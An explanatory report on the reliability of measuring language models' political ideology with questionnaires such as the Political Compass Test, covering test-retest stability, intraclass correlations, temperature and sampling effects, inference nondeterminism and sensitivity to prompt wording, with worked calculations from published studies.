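# Test-retest reliability and item response models in measuring the political ideology of language models

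## What a political score for a language model is, and what makes it reliable

Most published studies measure a language model's political ideology as a score on a questionnaire. A language model is a computer program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. Researchers show the model a list of political statements, record whether it agrees or disagrees with each, and turn the answers into a number that places it on a scale from left to right.

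Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has dealt with scores of this kind for over a century. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same respondents take the same questionnaire again. An item response model is a statistical model that separates the statement's effect on an answer from the respondent's. Psychologists developed both for people, and working well for people does not mean they work for language models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that human tests may be neither reliable nor valid for AI systems, because a change that a person would hardly notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, can substantially alter a model's answers.

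### From 62 answers to two scores

The Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire available since 2001, is common in this research and will serve as the example. According to Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, it has 62 items, each a single sentence such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" or "all authority should be questioned". The items cover country and world, the economy, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. Respondents answer each item with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They receive two scores from −10 to +10, an economic score running from left to right and a social score running from libertarian to authoritarian.

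Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, set out the scoring step by step. They sent each item to the model in a separate request, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and coded the reply from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They then looked up the weight that belongs to that code on that item. The weights are necessary because agreement with one statement points left while agreement with another points right, and some statements count for more than others. Eighteen items have economic weights, 43 have social weights and one counts for nothing. Adding up the weights gives two sums, and two fixed formulas put them on the scale of the test:

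economic score = economic sum / 8 + 0.38

social score = social sum / 19.5 + 2.41

A model whose economic weights add up to −48, for example, scores −48/8 + 0.38 = −5.62.

The website keeps its weights private. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the resulting scores. On 50 sets held out from the fitting, the formula missed the website's scores by about 0.003 points. They arrived at the same division of 18, 43 and one. They also found that going from one extreme answer to the other on a single economic item shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same change on a social item shifts the social score by 0.47 points.

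### Why the same model can get different scores

A language model's answers change between runs, and a few changed answers are enough to move its score visibly. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software can then draw one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how far the draws spread beyond the most probable one, and the seed is a number that fixes the random draws.

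Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 70% on some item and "disagree" 30%. In ten runs, each a complete questionnaire in a fresh conversation, it will agree with that item about seven times. Its answers to other items vary in the same way, so its total score changes from run to run. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word, which removes most of this variation along with any sign that the two answers were close in probability.

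Debevc and colleagues calculated how much scores would vary if a respondent picked every answer at random. Economic scores would have a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of about 2.0 points, and social scores would have an SD of about 1.2. The economic score is noisier because it is calculated from fewer items with heavier weights.

### True score and error

Classical test theory, the long-established framework for this problem, starts from one equation:

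observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a respondent would get over endless independent repetitions of the measurement. The error is whatever separates one observed score from that average, so the errors average out to zero by definition. The theory also assumes that errors have no relation to true scores. On that assumption the variances (squared SDs) simply add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from real differences between respondents:

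reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no error, and a reliability of 0 means that they contain only error. De la Torre, Sijtsma and Kreitchmann (2026) point out in *Revisiting reliability and measurement precision* that reliability is also the squared correlation between observed scores and true scores.

The word "true" is misleading here, because a true score is an average over repeated measurements, not a conviction inside the respondent. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that there is no single definition of a true score, because the average depends on what counts as a repetition, and the investigator decides that. With a language model, this decision covers nearly every condition of the test, since the researcher chooses the wording, answer format, language and temperature.

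Two researchers can correctly give the same model different true scores and error variances if they define the score over different wordings of the instructions. For example, a model might average −5.0 on the economic axis with one wording and −4.0 with another, with an SD of 0.5 across reruns of either wording. For a researcher interested only in the first wording, the true score is −5.0 and the error variance is 0.5² = 0.25. For a researcher who treats the two wordings as interchangeable and picks one at random for each run, the true score is −4.5. The choice of wording then shifts each score half a point up or down, which adds another 0.25 to the error variance and raises the error SD from 0.5 to 0.71.

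Published studies make this choice differently, and often implicitly. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used four reruns at a temperature of 0.5 as their benchmark for noise and examined translation and rewording separately. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) defined reliability as robustness to variations in the prompt, the text that a model receives. Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other conditions, so their coordinates describe averages across all those conditions.

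Strictly, a retest repeats the same questionnaire, but the term is sometimes used more loosely. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes the findings of Röttger and colleagues as "low test–retest reliability", although they changed the wording and the answer format and ran their models at a temperature of zero.

### The standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the SD of the errors, in points of the score itself. With repeated runs a researcher can estimate it directly: take the variance of each model's scores across its runs, average these variances over the models, and take the square root. If the reliability is already available, de la Torre and colleagues give an equivalent route:

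SEM = SD of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

The SEM and the reliability are easily confused, but the SEM measures the error in a model's score, while the reliability also depends on how far apart the models' true positions are. Suppose reruns of a questionnaire have an error SD of 0.5 points. In a mixed group of models whose true positions have an SD of 2.0, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94. In a group whose true positions have an SD of only 0.5, the same questionnaire with the same settings has a reliability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50. The SEM is 0.5 points in both groups.

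The reliability of a score depends on which models are being measured, so a figure for "the reliability of the Political Compass Test" has no clear meaning unless we know which models took it. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the example of a bathroom scale. It will show every time that a brick weighs more than a feather, but that doesn't show it can detect small differences between bricks from the same factory.

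### The intraclass correlation, with real models

To estimate reliability from repeated runs, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the variance between respondents divided by the total variance. It comes in several versions. Matheson recommends one for human retests that also allows for shifts between the first and second occasion, and notes that a simpler version tends to give similar results. The simpler one suits runs that are independent draws in no particular order:

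ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

Here k is the number of runs per model, MSW is the average variance of scores within a model, and MSB is k times the variance of the models' averages.

The English results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues include everything the formula requires. The table gives each model's average score over four runs and the SD across those runs.

| Model | Economic average | Economic run SD | Social average | Social run SD |
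|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | 0.28 | −3.87 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | 0.38 | −5.28 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | 0.41 | −6.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | 0.69 | −6.03 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | 0.25 | −5.35 | 0.38 |

On the economic axis, the five averages have a variance of 0.251, so MSB is 4 × 0.251 = 1.005. The run variances average 0.187. The ICC is therefore (1.005 − 0.187) / (1.005 + 3 × 0.187) = 0.52, so about half of the variance in single-run scores is noise. The same steps give an ICC of 0.86 on the social axis. The SEMs are similar, at 0.43 points on the economic axis and 0.35 on the social axis. Social scores are more reliable mainly because the models' averages vary more on that axis, with an SD of 0.89 against 0.50.

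For comparison, Matheson cites a psychometric convention that reliability should be at least 0.7 in basic research and at least 0.9 where important decisions depend on the score. But five models are too few to estimate either ICC precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for the economic ICC and from about 0.6 to 0.98 for the social one.

The choice of models matters as much with these data as in the invented example. Without GPT-3.5, which is far from the other models on the social axis, the social reliability drops from 0.86 to about 0.62. With only the three OpenAI models (those whose names begin with GPT), it is about 0.90. On the economic axis, in the same runs, those three models differ by 0.06 points, which is less than we would expect from reruns alone. Their ICC on that axis is negative, and Matheson advises treating a negative value as a reliability of zero.

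The run SDs also vary between models, from 0.25 for Mistral Large to 0.69 for Qwen-2.5 on the economic axis. *Bias and precision in true-score estimation* sets out how classical test theory allows for this: each respondent has its own distribution of scores over repetitions, and some are wider than others. A single SEM for all models is an average, and with four runs per model it is hard to say how much of the variation in SDs is due to chance.

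### Repeatable, valid, neutral

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. For example, a model might always pick the first answer on the list. On the Political Compass Test that answer is "strongly disagree", and Debevc and colleagues calculated that always choosing it produces an economic score of about 0.0 and a social score of about +4.36. Every run gives the same result, so the SEM is zero. A researcher who took the score at face value would report that the model is clearly authoritarian, even though the content of the statements had no influence on its answers.

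Reliability statistics cannot detect this mistake and may even improve because of it. Lee and Harris explain that a systematic bias harms validity but does not count as error. If the bias differs between respondents, it adds to the true variance and raises reliability. For example, if one model always picked the first answer while the others responded to the statements, the group's social scores would look more reliable.

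When researchers force a model to choose an option, it may answer "agree" in every run, but that answer may still be a poor guide to what the model tells its users. Röttger and colleagues found that, without an instruction to pick an option, several models gave no valid answer to any item. Of the 100 invalid replies they examined, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

A score near zero can come from a moderate model or from one that ignores the statements. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options and of the answer labels, then averaged over all the arrangements to cancel out any tendency to pick the first answer. A model that always picks the first answer therefore scores at the exact centre of the compass. The smallest model in their study, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, landed near the centre, but its most probable answer was one of the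 two "strongly" options on nearly 80% of the items. Half of those answers pointed towards the libertarian left, exactly the share expected by chance, so it would be wrong to call the model a centrist when its strong answers had simply cancelled out.

### What error does to a comparison

Most people who look up a political score want to compare it with another model's score or with an earlier version's. The SEM determines how large a difference must be before it means much. Matheson's formula for the smallest detectable difference between two single measurements, at the usual 95% level, is 1.96 × √2 × SEM, or about 1.2 points for the economic SEM of 0.43. If a model's economic score is −5.6 in one run before an update and −4.9 in one run after it, rerunning an unchanged model could easily have produced the same shift. In the English economic results above, only one of the ten possible pairs,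 Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, differs by more than 1.2 points.

Low reliability also means that a single score tends to overstate a model's distance from the group average. De la Torre and colleagues give a standard correction, which multiplies that distance by the reliability. With a reliability of 0.52, if a model scores one point to the left of the average in a single run, the best estimate of its position is about half a point to the left.

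Measurement error also shrinks correlations. If the true correlation between models' economic position and an exactly known property, such as their size, were 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.6 × √0.52 = 0.43 on average. A researcher with few models could easily miss the relationship.

All of these corrections require an estimate of the error, which much of the early literature lacks. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models by February 2024. Eight did not report settings such as temperature. Judging by the descriptions of their methods, six of those eight very likely ran each prompt only once at a temperature above zero.

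## Giving the same questionnaire again: seeds, temperature and sessions

Repeated-run stability is the agreement between runs that use the same model version, items, wording, order, language and settings. It is the narrowest kind of test-retest reliability. Researchers can measure it on single items, as the share of answers that stay the same from one run to the next, or on the total score, as the SD across runs. The two measures can differ because changes in individual answers may cancel out in the total. If ten of 62 answers change between two runs, five moving the score left and five moving it right, the total may barely move.

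Runs differ mainly because the software draws answers at random. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic usually has a smaller effect, but it can change an output even at a temperature of zero.

### What temperature does to a divided answer

Before picking a word, a language model calculates a raw number for every candidate. The software divides these numbers by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between the leading candidate and the rest. With only two possible answers, the effect is easy to work out. If a model agrees with probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it agrees with probability

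p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose the model's probability of agreeing with an item, p, is 0.60 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so p rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. At zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always agrees. Two runs match when both agree or both disagree, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)², using the value of p at that temperature. The probability of a match is therefore 52% at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5 and 100% at zero. Greedy decoding produces perfectly consistent answers even though the model was close to evenly split at a temperature of 1.

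The average score changes too. For example, a model might give the left answer with probability 0.60 on each of 18 economic items, where each left answer moves the score 0.2 points left and each right answer moves it 0.2 points right.

| Temperature | Probability of the left answer | Chance that two runs match on an item | Average score | SD across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 52% | −0.7 | 0.83 |
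| 0.5 | 0.69 | 57% | −1.4 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | −3.6 | 0 |

The same model looks almost centrist at a temperature of 1 and clearly left-wing at zero. Real models differ less between settings, because most of their answers are more lopsided than 60 to 40 and their leanings on separate items partly cancel out. Still, for any model with divided answers, each temperature has its own true score, so a run at zero is not just a less noisy measurement of the score at 1.

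Fixing the seed can give the same false impression of stability, because a second run then reproduces the first even if the answers were nearly random. A fixed seed is useful for checking someone else's results, but measuring run-to-run variation requires a different seed for each run.

The calculation above assumes that the model answers straight away. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so the temperature also affects every word of the reasoning. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, compared models with and without reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, using personality questionnaires in shuffled order. With reasoning, answers to the same question varied more between runs. Yet in most models from two of the families tested, the answers became more certain, as measured by the model's own probabilities. Probably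 each chain of reasoning leads firmly to one answer, but different runs produce different chains. For such a model, the probability of the final answer in one run is a poor guide to how often other runs would give the same answer.

### Why outputs can differ at a temperature of zero

Greedy decoding often produces different text when the same prompt is run again, though in theory it shouldn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

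A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds up the numbers for each request. The same question sent twice may therefore produce slightly different probabilities if the server is busier the second time. If two words are almost tied, that can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ. Many engineers had blamed chips that work in parallel and finish their parts of the calculation in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this is not the main cause, since the same set of requests gives exactly the same result each time.

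To see how often this happens, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or word fragments). At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same problem in SGLang, a program for running language models, and also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source.

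For a political questionnaire, the size of this effect should depend on how much the model writes. If it answers one item with a single digit, rounding can matter only when the top two digits are almost equally likely. If it reasons at length, or answers the whole questionnaire in one output, an early difference can affect everything after it. Researchers can remove the problem if they run an open model on their own machines, but usually not if they use a company's online service. In that case, even at a temperature of zero, they have reason to repeat the questionnaire a few times to see whether the answers change.

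### Why averaging over runs helps

If runs are independent, averaging them reduces the error in a predictable way. Let a single run have an error SD of σ. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of R runs has an error variance of Rσ². Dividing the sum by R to get the average divides the variance by R², which leaves σ²/R. The error SD of the average is therefore

σ / √R

In the English runs of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the economic score had an SEM of 0.43 points for a single run. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so the average of four runs has an error SD of about 0.22, and the average of 20 runs about 0.10.

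The formula covers only the error that differs between runs. If the wording of the instructions shifts every run half a point to the left of where other wordings would put it, the average of a thousand runs will still be half a point too far left. If all the runs are identical because the temperature is zero or the seed is fixed, averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

### Twenty runs of eleven models

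To measure run-to-run variation directly, Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, used 62 statements in French, modelled on the Political Compass Test. They gave the statements 20 times to each of 11 models: ChatGPT, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and 4.2, LLaMA 3.1, 3.3 and 4, Meta AI, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3. They used public web interfaces and report no temperature, so the results apply to each product under its provider's settings. Some interfaces also chose the model version automatically, so the runs of "ChatGPT", for example, may not all have come from the same model.

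The prompt told the model to rate every statement from 1 to 4, to add no comments and not to answer as a neutral observer. Anthropic's Claude was meant to be part of the study but repeatedly refused to give ratings. The results therefore cover only the models that complied and don't show how stable Claude's answers would have been.

For most models, the running average of the scores settled within five to ten runs. LLaMA 3.1, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek, took longer on the economic axis. Hanna and Hanna conclude that 20 runs leave a comfortable margin. That may be right, but a running average flattens out however noisy the scores are, because the tenth run moves it only a tenth of the way to the new score. The σ/√R formula is a better guide to precision. It puts the error at 45% of the single-run error after five runs, 32% after ten and 22% after 20.

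The differences between models were large compared with the differences between runs. The study put all 220 scores on each axis in order and tested whether the models' ranks differed, using a method called the Kruskal–Wallis test. The test statistic, H, was 165.8 on the economic axis and 181.6 on the social axis. With 11 models and 220 runs, the share of variance that model identity explains is

(H − 11 + 1) / (220 − 11)

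which gives 75% for the economic axis and 82% for the social axis. The paper calls these shares of the variance in scores. Strictly, they are shares of the variance in ranks, because the test ignores how far apart the scores are. They are close to an ICC calculated on ranks: if we took one run from each model, roughly a quarter of the variation in economic rank and a fifth of the variation in social rank would be noise. Like any reliability, these figures depend on the selection of models, and this one included some that stood well apart from the others.

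Hanna and Hanna compared the models in pairs and, after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in 38 of 55 pairs on the economic axis and 41 on the social axis. Mistral and Qwen differed significantly only on the social axis. Meta AI, an assistant that runs on LLaMA 4, differed significantly on both axes from LLaMA 4, which the researchers accessed through another company's website. Different model versions could explain the gap, as could hidden instructions or settings in the interface. Researchers who report a score for "LLaMA 4" should say where they accessed it.

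Grok 4.2 scored slightly closer to the centre than Grok 4.1, and the difference was significant on both axes. With 20 runs of each version, sampling noise probably doesn't explain the change. The study can't show what caused it, or whether it would appear with another wording. The paper states that Grok 4.2 differed from every other model on both axes, but its table shows no significant difference from LLaMA 3.1 on the social axis.

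### Which answers change

Stability varied widely between models. Qwen3 answered 53 of the 62 items the same way in all 20 runs, while LLaMA 3.1 did so for only four. LLaMA 3.1's answers to the statement "my country, right or wrong" had an SD of 1.32, higher than the SD of about 1.12 expected from picking one of the four options at random.

In most other models, unstable answers moved between two neighbouring options, which can still mean a switch between agreeing and disagreeing. ChatGPT's ratings of the statement that land shouldn't be a commodity averaged 2.55 with an SD of 0.51, so it must have chosen "agree" in 11 runs and "disagree" in nine. A researcher who gave the questionnaire only once would have recorded one of these answers as ChatGPT's view on land ownership.

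Answers varied least on items where nearly all models took an extreme position, such as rejecting the claim that some disabled people should not be allowed to have children. They varied more on taxation, trade, private healthcare and multiculturalism. But these figures pool all the runs of all the models, so they mix disagreement between models with changes within a model. Only the figures for individual models measure run-to-run stability.

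The model gave all 62 answers in one output. Because a language model generates each token based on everything before it, the answer to item 40 depended on the 39 earlier answers. The answers within a run were therefore not independent of each other, although the 20 runs were.

This dependence can make total scores more or less stable. Suppose the contribution of each of 18 items to the economic score has an SD of 0.2 points. If the answers vary independently, the score has an SD of 0.2 × √18 = 0.85. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.2, because a run that starts further left tends to continue that way, the variance is 18 × 0.2² × (1 + 17 × 0.2) = 3.17 and the SD is 1.78, more than twice as large. If the model instead balanced left-wing answers with right-wing ones, the SD would be smaller than under independence. Levy Yeyati and colleagues sent each item in a separate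 request, so their run SDs don't include this effect and are not directly comparable with those from a single long output.

### Do generation settings move the average?

If temperature can change a model's true score, results should differ between studies that use different settings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* looked for such differences in four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3), with four to eight billion parameters. It varied the temperature and two other settings. One, top-k, restricts the random draw to the k most probable tokens. The other, the number of beams, is how many alternative continuations the software keeps while it searches for the most probable text. With two values for each setting and ten wordings of the instruction, each model had up to 80 combinations.

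Neither temperature nor top-k had a significant effect on either axis in any of the four models. The researchers compared the average scores at two values of each setting using F, which divides the variation between the two groups by the variation within them and should be around 1 if the setting has no effect. F was between 0.001 and 0.53 for temperature and at most 0.12 for top-k.

The number of beams did significantly affect Falcon's scores on both axes. The tables also show a clear effect on Llama 3's social score (p = 0.0001), which the paper's text does not mention. For 8 Values, a similar online quiz with four scales, the text reports no significant effect from any of the settings, but the tables show that the number of beams affected all four of Falcon's scores and one each of Llama 3's and Mistral's.

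The temperature results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The test compared averages, so it couldn't detect a change in spread. A model might average −5 at both temperatures, with an SD of 0.1 at one and 1.0 at the other, and F would still be close to zero. The test was also insensitive to small shifts in the average. Each wording appeared at both temperatures, so differences between wordings cancelled out when the averages were compared but still increased the variation within each group. That would explain why F was so often far below 1. Comparing the two temperatures separately for each wording would have been more sensitive.

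The temperature setting may not have been active in every test. For Falcon and Mistral on the 8 Values quiz, F was around 10⁻³⁰ or smaller, so the average scores at the two temperatures were identical apart from rounding. Perhaps these models' answers were so lopsided that no random draw ever changed one. But the same result would appear if the software had not been sampling at all, since temperature then has no effect. The study shows that the two temperatures produced similar average scores in four small models, but it does not show that one run is enough.

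### Later sessions and earlier conversation

The repeats described so far were runs under the same conditions. Psychologists usually leave days or weeks between a test and a retest, and Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) did the same in an early study, *Personality testing of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models a set of personality questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and, for a revised version of the study, six more models in June 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. They prompted the models to pretend to be human.

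For Llama 3, 17 of the 21 scales reached at least fair agreement between the two dates, compared with 16 for GPT-4o, six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. One of the 21 was a political scale with three items, on economic left and right, progressive and conservative views, and the importance of religion. Its weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 1.00 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.80 for Llama 3, 0.25 for GPT-4, 0.00 for Mixtral and −0.29 for Gemini.

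These political figures are weak evidence, since each comes from three pairs of answers. A more general flaw is that Bodroža and colleagues calculated agreement across the items within one model, so the result depends on how much the model's answers differ from item to item. Suppose a model answers "3" to all seven items of a scale on the first day and changes one answer on the second. Six of seven answers match, but kappa is zero, because six matches are also expected by chance, given how often each answer occurred. If no answer changes, kappa is undefined, as happened with GPT-3 and Mixtral on a scale of public self-consciousness. A low coefficient in this study can therefore mean unstable answers or very uniform ones.

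The five-day gap probably made little difference. Bodroža and colleagues report that no model received an update in between, and an unchanged model retains nothing from the first test, so they were in effect comparing two runs of the same version of each model.

Earlier turns in the same conversation can matter much more. Tosato and colleagues tested this with PERSIST, a large set of experiments on 25 open models that also used personality questionnaires rather than political ones. The models either received each question in a fresh conversation or could see the earlier questions and answers from the same questionnaire. The researchers used many paraphrases of each question and measured how much the answers varied.

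Seeing the earlier conversation made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. This may be because larger models are better at staying consistent with what they have already written, but the experiment did not test this, and four models are little evidence for a general rule about size.

Most of the PERSIST experiments, including this one, ran at a temperature of zero, so the variation came from changes in the wording or order of the questions rather than from random sampling. It therefore doesn't estimate run-to-run noise, but it does show that the way a questionnaire is delivered can affect its stability. The order of the items can influence the answers in a continuous conversation, but not when each item goes into a fresh one. Tosato and colleagues found that shuffling the questions alone produced large shifts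 in personality scores. The French study by Hanna and Hanna carries the same risk because it used a single long output, and they could not have detected an order effect because they kept the same order in all 20 runs.

### Are models more stable than people?

People don't always give the same answers twice either, so their consistency could serve as a benchmark. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the core questions of the General Social Survey, a major survey of American attitudes and behaviour, twice, two weeks apart. Across 150 questions, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

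Agreement depends heavily on the type of question. It was 88.4% for questions with two possible answers, 86.0% for several unordered categories and 72.3% for an ordered scale. The Political Compass Test uses an ordered scale with four options, so 72% is a closer comparison than 80%. The comparison is still rough because the survey covers much more than politics and its scales vary in length.

In the same study, the researchers twice gave Claude Opus 5.5 long transcripts of interviews with 200 of the participants and asked it to answer as each person would. The model repeated 96% of its answers, or 95% when it also had the participants' survey responses. The 200 people themselves repeated 80%. But the model was imitating particular individuals from those transcripts, so these figures do not show how stable its answers would be if it answered for itself.

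They also don't show that the model has firmer opinions than people do. In a human retest, agreement rises when people remember and repeat their first answers, and falls when they are in a different mood, pay less attention or have changed their minds. None of this applies to a fresh run of an unchanged model, which has no memory of the first run. Only sampling and rounding can change the answer, and the researcher controls the sampling.

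The temperature a researcher chooses can make the same model less stable than people, about as stable or more stable. Suppose a model agrees with a two-option item with probability 0.80 at a temperature of 1. Two runs will give the same answer 68% of the time at that temperature, 89% of the time at 0.5 and always at zero, compared with 88% for people on two-option questions.

Returning to a public chatbot after two weeks, when the company may have changed the model or its hidden instructions, would be closer to the human retest. The result would include real change as well as noise, as it does with people. To separate the two, researchers need several runs on each occasion to show how much the scores vary on a single day.

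## Changing the wording, the answer format or the language

Equivalent-forms reliability is the agreement between versions of a questionnaire that should mean the same thing. Researchers give two versions to the same respondents and correlate the scores or, for single items, calculate the share of answers that stay the same. Psychologists usually compare reworded items. With language models, researchers also vary the instructions, the answer format, the order of the options and the language.

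A model can give the same answers on every run and still have no equivalent-forms reliability. Suppose that, at a temperature of zero, a model always agrees that "companies pay too much tax" and always disagrees that "the tax burden on companies is too high". If this happened on every economic item, the model might score −4 with one version of the questionnaire and +4 with the other. The standard error of measurement from reruns would be zero for both versions, so a researcher who used only one of them would not see the problem.

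### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 12 early studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that only three had tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. One put the items in 100 random orders and found substantial variation in the scores. Another negated the items, and GPT-3.5 then scored much closer to the centre.

In their own experiment, Röttger and colleagues left the 62 statements unchanged and varied only the question that came before them. For example, they replaced "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with "what is your view" or "how do you perceive". They ran the models at a temperature of zero, so random sampling could not explain any differences. They tested only Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most often picked a valid option. The prompt also warned that the user would lose their job if the model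 did not choose an option.

Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective" on a statement, but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state your opinion", but −1.5 and −1.9 when the prompt used "perceive". On the economic axis, "perceive" therefore produced Mistral's more left-wing score but GPT-3.5's more right-wing one, so no fixed correction for that word would work for both models.

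Each pair shows the two most distant of a model's ten results, so it overstates the typical effect of changing the wording. If scores under different wordings follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of ten are about three SDs apart on average. Mistral's economic gap of 2.4 points then suggests an SD of roughly 0.8 between wordings, and GPT-3.5's gap of 1.7 suggests about 0.55.

Across ten wordings of the question, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

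A temperature of zero can make such contradictions look larger than they are. If a model at a temperature of 1 agrees 52% of the time under one wording and 48% under another, at zero it will always agree under the first and always disagree under the second. Debevc and colleagues saw this effect when they recalculated the scores of four larger models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The total variation stayed roughly the same, but at low temperatures more of it came from changes in the prompt and less from the spread of answers to any one prompt.

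Röttger and colleagues also replaced the multiple-choice format with ten writing tasks, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the statement. On 19 items for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of the written texts. No item changed in the opposite direction. On economic items, about two thirds of the changes moved the answer to the right. A tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in written texts, would produce this one-way shift from agreement to disagreement whatever the statements were about.

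### Five tests for each statement

Ceron and colleagues turned the problem into a set of tests that a model passes or fails on each statement. They took 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are websites that show voters which parties share their views, in seven European countries. They used English translations and required a positive or negative answer. The tests work as follows:

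1. **Sampling.** The model answers the same prompt 30 times. The researchers resample these answers 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the share of positive ones, and the model passes if the interval excludes both 45% and 55%. With 30 usable answers, about 22 must be on the same side.
2. **Paraphrase.** Three rewordings must produce the same stance as the original.
3. **Negation.** Adding "not" to the statement must reverse the stance.
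4. **Opposite.** Replacing the main verb or adjective with its opposite, such as "reduce" for "expand", must also reverse it.
5. **Label order.** Swapping the two answer labels in the instruction must leave the stance unchanged.

The researchers repeated all these tests with six different instructions. A model that agrees with everything passes the sampling, paraphrase and label-order tests on every statement, but it fails the negation and opposite tests, which reverse the statement's meaning.

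For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements, along with one paraphrase, one negation and one opposite of each. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Ideally, kappa would be 1 for paraphrases and close to −1 for reversed statements. The last column covers all 239 statements.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite | Same answer with all six instructions |
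|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 36% |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 67% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 75% |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | not tested |

Llama 2 70B did as well as the students on paraphrases but much worse on reversed statements. The students' results were also far from −1, so some of the reversed statements were probably confusing or not true opposites.

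Ceron and colleagues then calculated each model's political leaning using only the statements it had passed. They concluded that a left-wing leaning was reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, which in their study meant GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Even those models lacked a consistent stance on migration, and they tended to support law-and-order policies. The filter removes answers that depend on the wording, but each model passes a different set of statements, so two models' scores no longer come from the same questionnaire.

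### From ten wordings to 500

Testing ten wordings of a statement gives only a rough estimate of how often a model would agree with it across all possible wordings. If the model would agree with 50% of them, an estimate from ten randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for 500 wordings.

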